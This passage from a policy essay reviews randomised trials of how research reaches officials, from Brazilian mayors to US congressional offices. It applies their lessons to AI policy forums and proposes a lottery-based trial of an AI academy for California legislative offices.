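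The British government has since run a new pandemic exercise, Pegasus. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (July 2025), it promised to use the exercise's interim findings in the next pandemic strategy. The document also lists each of the inquiry's recommendations and what the government has done about it so far, so anyone can see what is missing.

No AI exercise has a public list like that yet. Shamir and colleagues have published the priorities from Germany, the Netherlands and France, but RAND, AISI and Mila cannot order ministries to carry them out, so only the three governments can write the action plans. They could start with the item that costs least, a written threshold for when an AI-enabled attack should go to the cabinet.

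## Experiments on whether contact with researchers changes policy

Few AI forums have had a comparison group, and the experiments on scenarios measured planners' judgements but not what they did at work afterwards. Researchers in tax, family policy and development aid have gone further, with some using lotteries to decide which officials got the research and some tracking what those officials did for up to two years.

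### Brazilian mayors and a letter to taxpayers

In late 2016, newly elected mayors from across Brazil attended a training convention in Brasília. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) took 1,818 of these mayors and randomly invited 881 to an extra 45-minute session. A local instructor presented several trials of letters reminding people to pay their taxes, a cheap way to raise revenue. She showed a sample letter and gave each mayor a short printed brief. The other 937 could attend everything else at the convention. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls to ask whether the town sent such reminders, and 81 percent of the towns answered.

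About 32 percent of the uninvited towns sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors came, and mayors who choose to attend a session on research may run their towns differently anyway. The researchers therefore compared all the invited towns with all the uninvited ones, found a gap of roughly four points, and attributed it to the 38 percent who attended.

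After the session, mayors who attended gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work. So did their tax officials, who had probably learned this from the mayor or the brief. The session did not make towns more likely to offer financial rewards for paying on time, so it seems to have done more than remind mayors that tax matters. But Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well, which is important for AI because anyone can make a recommendation.

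In a separate experiment, the researchers measured whether 764 local officials, mostly mayors, wanted evidence. Participants gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of one study on programmes for young children. They gave up more tickets for large studies, but no more for studies from Colombia or Jamaica than for American ones. About a quarter of those who saw a result did not change their estimate. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials also prefer larger studies, as well as studies from places like their own, but do not prefer experiments to observational research.

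### Researchers for congressional offices

Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested a longer form of contact in the US Congress in 2019. They randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups, and did the same with 226 researchers. For the first group of offices, trained staff asked what each office was working on in child and family policy, matched it with a small team of researchers and arranged meetings. The other offices got publicly available research material. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that an earlier pilot with ten offices had produced 79 requests for evidence, so there was some demand for the service.

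About six months later, staff in the matched offices rated research 7 percent more highly as a way to understand issues than staff in the other offices did. They did not rate it more highly as a direct basis for decisions or as support for a position they already held. The researchers also read the 405 child and family bills that the 96 offices had introduced since the programme began, and found language about research evidence in 108 of them. Such bills came from 23.3 percent more of the matched offices than of the others.

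That measure included bills that cited findings, but also bills that only called for new studies, so a bill ordering a report on foster care could count as using evidence even if it ignored everything already known. The trial did not measure whether the bills described the research correctly, became law or helped any children. The team had also developed the programme it was testing, according to the Penn State article *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*. The lottery protects the comparison, but an outside group should repeat the trial.

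Researchers who got only standard training had less contact with policymakers by the end, while those in the matching programme kept up theirs. An AI company or university deciding whether to send its scientists to such meetings might care about this as much as about the effect on bills.

### Why American cities dropped letters that worked

Running a trial together brings a city department and researchers into very close contact. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government. They tested changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, later asked every department whether it still used the wording it had tested, and found that the departments had adopted it in 27 percent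 of cases.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. In a policy brief on the study, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that departments adopted 30 percent of the versions that had clearly worked and 25 percent of those that had no effect or did harm. Experts had predicted 47 percent and 11 percent. Whether the city had been sending a similar letter before the trial mattered more. Departments adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases where it had, but in only 6 of 52 where the trial had introduced a new letter.

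DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap to inertia. Rewording a letter that already goes out every month is a small job, but sending a new one requires someone to set up the mailing. Printing costs cannot explain the gap, because it was just as wide for emails, and it also appeared between departments of the same city. However, cities were not randomly assigned to have an existing letter, so some hidden difference could still be responsible.

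Forgetting the results wasn't the problem either. Of 15 staff members who said they remembered their trial's results, 14 recalled them correctly, in some cases years later. When researchers asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes, the employees ranked priority from senior decision-makers above money, staff and training, and put stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had if they had kept every version that worked.

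### How people revise their beliefs

Officials can also misread results. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, questioned 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 percent were policymakers, mostly programme officers and middle-ranking ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency employees.

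Participants first assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects a programme might have on school enrolment. They then saw invented results, better or worse than they had expected and with narrow or wide margins of error, and estimated the effect again. On average they moved further towards good news than towards bad. They also gave too little extra weight to precise results, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical participant would think the programme about 9 percent more effective than the evidence justified, and that the range in which they felt sure the true effect lay would be 31 percent too narrow.

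Hjort and colleagues did not find the same bias towards good news among Brazilian officials, but their test was imprecise for the larger studies. The Brazilian officials also saw real results, whereas Vivalt and Coville used hypothetical ones to measure the bias. Vivalt and Coville's policymakers were more certain of their first estimates than the researchers were, even though they knew less about the programmes.

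In another part of their study, participants divided a small fund of real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw evidence of larger effects from the cash payments gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the fund. Evidence can therefore change spending, at least when the person who reads it also controls the budget and can act at once.

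### What changes when the subject is AI

All these programmes had known or measurable effects. Several trials had shown that reminder letters increase tax payments, so Hjort and colleagues could treat adoption as success. No such trial exists for a 30-day review of new models or a safety framework. If a forum persuaded 10 percent more governments to adopt a 30-day review, that would show the forum had influence, but the review might still be a mistake. A trial on AI policy therefore has to measure whether officials understand the subject better as well as whether they do what the speakers want.

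Tax letters are also cheap and almost nobody objects to them, whereas rules for AI cost companies money and parties are beginning to disagree about them. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators and followed debates in three states to study how AI becomes a partisan issue. A legislator whose party has taken a position is less free to act on a briefing than a mayor choosing the wording of a letter.

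AI also changes faster. A letter that worked in 2016 probably still worked when the interviewers telephoned two years later, but the OECD's slowest scenario for AI in 2030 was out of date when the paper came out. After a single session on AI capabilities, officials could be confident in beliefs that were wrong by the time of the follow-up survey. This favours regular contact over one large event, though none of the four studies compared the two.

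The finding about inertia probably applies best to AI policy. Governments are often setting up AI procedures for the first time, so they are more like the cities with new letters than those with old ones. A forum's advice is more likely to last if it goes into a document that officials already have to produce, such as the EU's regular review of its Code of Practice or the yearly advice on definitions under California's SB 53.

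Neglecting precision may do more harm in AI than in aid. If a company reports that its safeguards stopped all 20 attacks in a test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent. If they had stopped all of 2,000 attacks, the same calculation would give about 0.15 percent. An official who hears only "no attack succeeded" can't tell the two results apart. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw the number of people in a study instead of a margin of error, so testers should probably tell officials how many attacks they tried.

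### Tests of AI courses and briefings

One randomised trial, run in late 2021 before ChatGPT's release, has tested outreach about AI itself. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got factual information about AI, others got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and a control group got only a description of the think tank. Compared with the control group, facts raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, but the difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better.

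The trial counted clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, as engagement, so it shows how to get legislators' attention but not what they did with the information. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more. A forum that relies on volunteers will therefore probably attract the offices that need it least.

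Between 2024 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of an AI briefing, course or fellowship for officials, or a before-and-after survey of a large one. The closest study is *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians*, a pilot in Norway by Hopsø and Svanæs. Three members of youth parties, aged 15 to 17, spent three hours learning how AI works. They stretched string across a pinboard to predict house prices and trained a simple model to tell squares from triangles. All three said afterwards that the workshop was useful, and one took bias more seriously. Because the pilot had three participants and no control group, it shows only that the exercises are practical. Hopsø and Svanæs found no earlier studies of AI courses for lawmakers, and hope to teach members of the Norwegian parliament next.

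The number of courses is growing. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran for three days in August. California's scientific advisory council, CCST, piloted an academy on AI for legislative staff in autumn 2025 and planned a full launch for 2026, according to GovTech's *Academy on AI Offers Educational Resources to Lawmakers*. The academy's backers include the Kapor Foundation and other charitable foundations, according to Omidyar Network's *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to Support California Policymakers*.

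According to the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff before any training and found uneven knowledge and large gaps on AI governance. Most organisers skip such a baseline survey. Repeating it after the training would give the Assembly a before-and-after comparison with little extra work, but would not separate the effect of the course from the effect of a year of news about AI.

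Fellowships place technical specialists in legislators' offices for months. They may be the closest form of contact and the hardest to evaluate, because fellows draft, advise and attend meetings alongside permanent staff, and it is hard to tell which sentences of a bill are theirs. Slides by Wagstaff (2026), who worked in the Senate as an AI fellow, list Google, Microsoft and Meta among the affiliations of the 2023–24 group. An office may learn a great deal from a Google engineer, but it may also come to share Google's view of the subject.

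### Informants with a stake

The Brazilian instructor had nothing to gain from a town sending reminder letters, but many of the people who know the most about AI work for companies that officials may regulate. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry gains influence. Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems officials think about, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine their control of information. The interviews show what these experts worry about, but not how often companies succeed in changing policy.

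Even companies' confidential papers may not show whether the companies changed a rule, as with the discrimination checks in the EU's Code. An engineer who says a proposed test is impractical may be right or may be protecting their employer.

Money can also affect who gets a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who had donated. The group told a random selection of the offices about the donations. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. A company with both money and rare knowledge can use either to gain access.

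Officials now also get information from AI companies without meeting anyone, by using their chatbots. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. Twenty-seven percent said AI informs their views on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. The survey does not show that chatbots' answers favour the companies that make them. But officials who ask a chatbot about AI regulation are relying on a product whose maker has an interest in the answer, and they may not think of it that way.

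One remedy is to give officials more sources that have no stake in the outcome. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports interviews with legislators about health policy. One wished that "our bill ideas were driven by evidence instead of lobbyists", and all of them thought the best step would be to set up and expand independent research agencies like the state's health benefits programme, which analyses bills for the legislature. Such an agency would help with AI too, if it could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for AI companies. University researchers would only partly solve the problem, since many depend on those companies for funding or computing power.

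Wei and colleagues propose more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, stricter disclosure and ethics rules, and better access for civil society. Expertise inside government seems the most useful of these. Disclosure warns an official that a speaker has an interest, but it doesn't show which of the speaker's claims are wrong. A colleague who has tested models can often identify the wrong ones. Disclosure rules still take little effort, and they let people outside the meeting look for a pattern.

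### A trial that an AI forum could run

California's academy would be a practical place for a trial. The legislature has 120 members, each with an office, and the academy was already drafting rules for choosing staff. It could invite every office to a forum of four half-day meetings with university researchers, model testers and company engineers. A lottery could assign 60 offices to attend in autumn 2027, after the legislature finishes its work for the year, and the other 60 to attend in autumn 2028. The lottery should choose whole offices, because people who work together will tell each other what they learn.

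All 120 offices would answer a survey before the lottery. Afterwards, an independent evaluator would collect the measures below and compare the offices by lottery result, whether or not they turned up.

| Measure | When | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with a deadline, such as whether the state will fine a developer under SB 53 by June 2028 | Before the draw, and in January 2028 for events later that year | Whether expectations became more accurate, once the events are known |
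| A made-up company safety summary with six planted faults, such as a test with only 20 attacks | Before the draw, then different versions in January and September 2028 | Whether staff can spot a weak claim, and still can months later |
| The people and sources each office consulted on its latest AI bill | Before the draw and in September 2028 | Whether offices heard from a wider range of people or mostly from companies |
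| AI bills and amendments, marked by experts who don't know which offices attended | January to August 2028 | Whether offices used evidence, and described it correctly |

The first two measures don't require deciding which policy is right. The fourth follows Crowley and colleagues but adds a check on accuracy. The evaluator could also ask legislators where they stand on particular proposals, since *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings affect legislators' positions.

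With 60 offices in each group, the trial could detect a gain in knowledge that lifted a typical office above about 70 percent of those still waiting, but it would be far too small to detect a modest change in bills. To detect a rise from 32 to 42 percent, as in Brazil, the evaluator would need more than 700 offices, even if every invited office attended. Schiff and Schiff emailed ten times that number, so several states could use the same questions and pool their answers.

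A pooled trial could also test the worry about companies through a second random assignment. In half of the meetings, a company engineer would present the firm's safety results and take questions. In the other half, an independent tester who had seen the same results would reply to the engineer before questions began. If staff in the first half found fewer of the planted faults and ended up closer to the company's position, organisers would know that having a critic present makes a difference. If both halves gave the same answers, that would be some reassurance about closed company briefings.

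The evaluator should publish the plan before the draw and the results whatever they are. If staff who attended got better at finding faults but their bills didn't change, the academy would have less reason to pay for more teaching. It could instead help committee staff use what they learned in the written analysis they already prepare for each bill.
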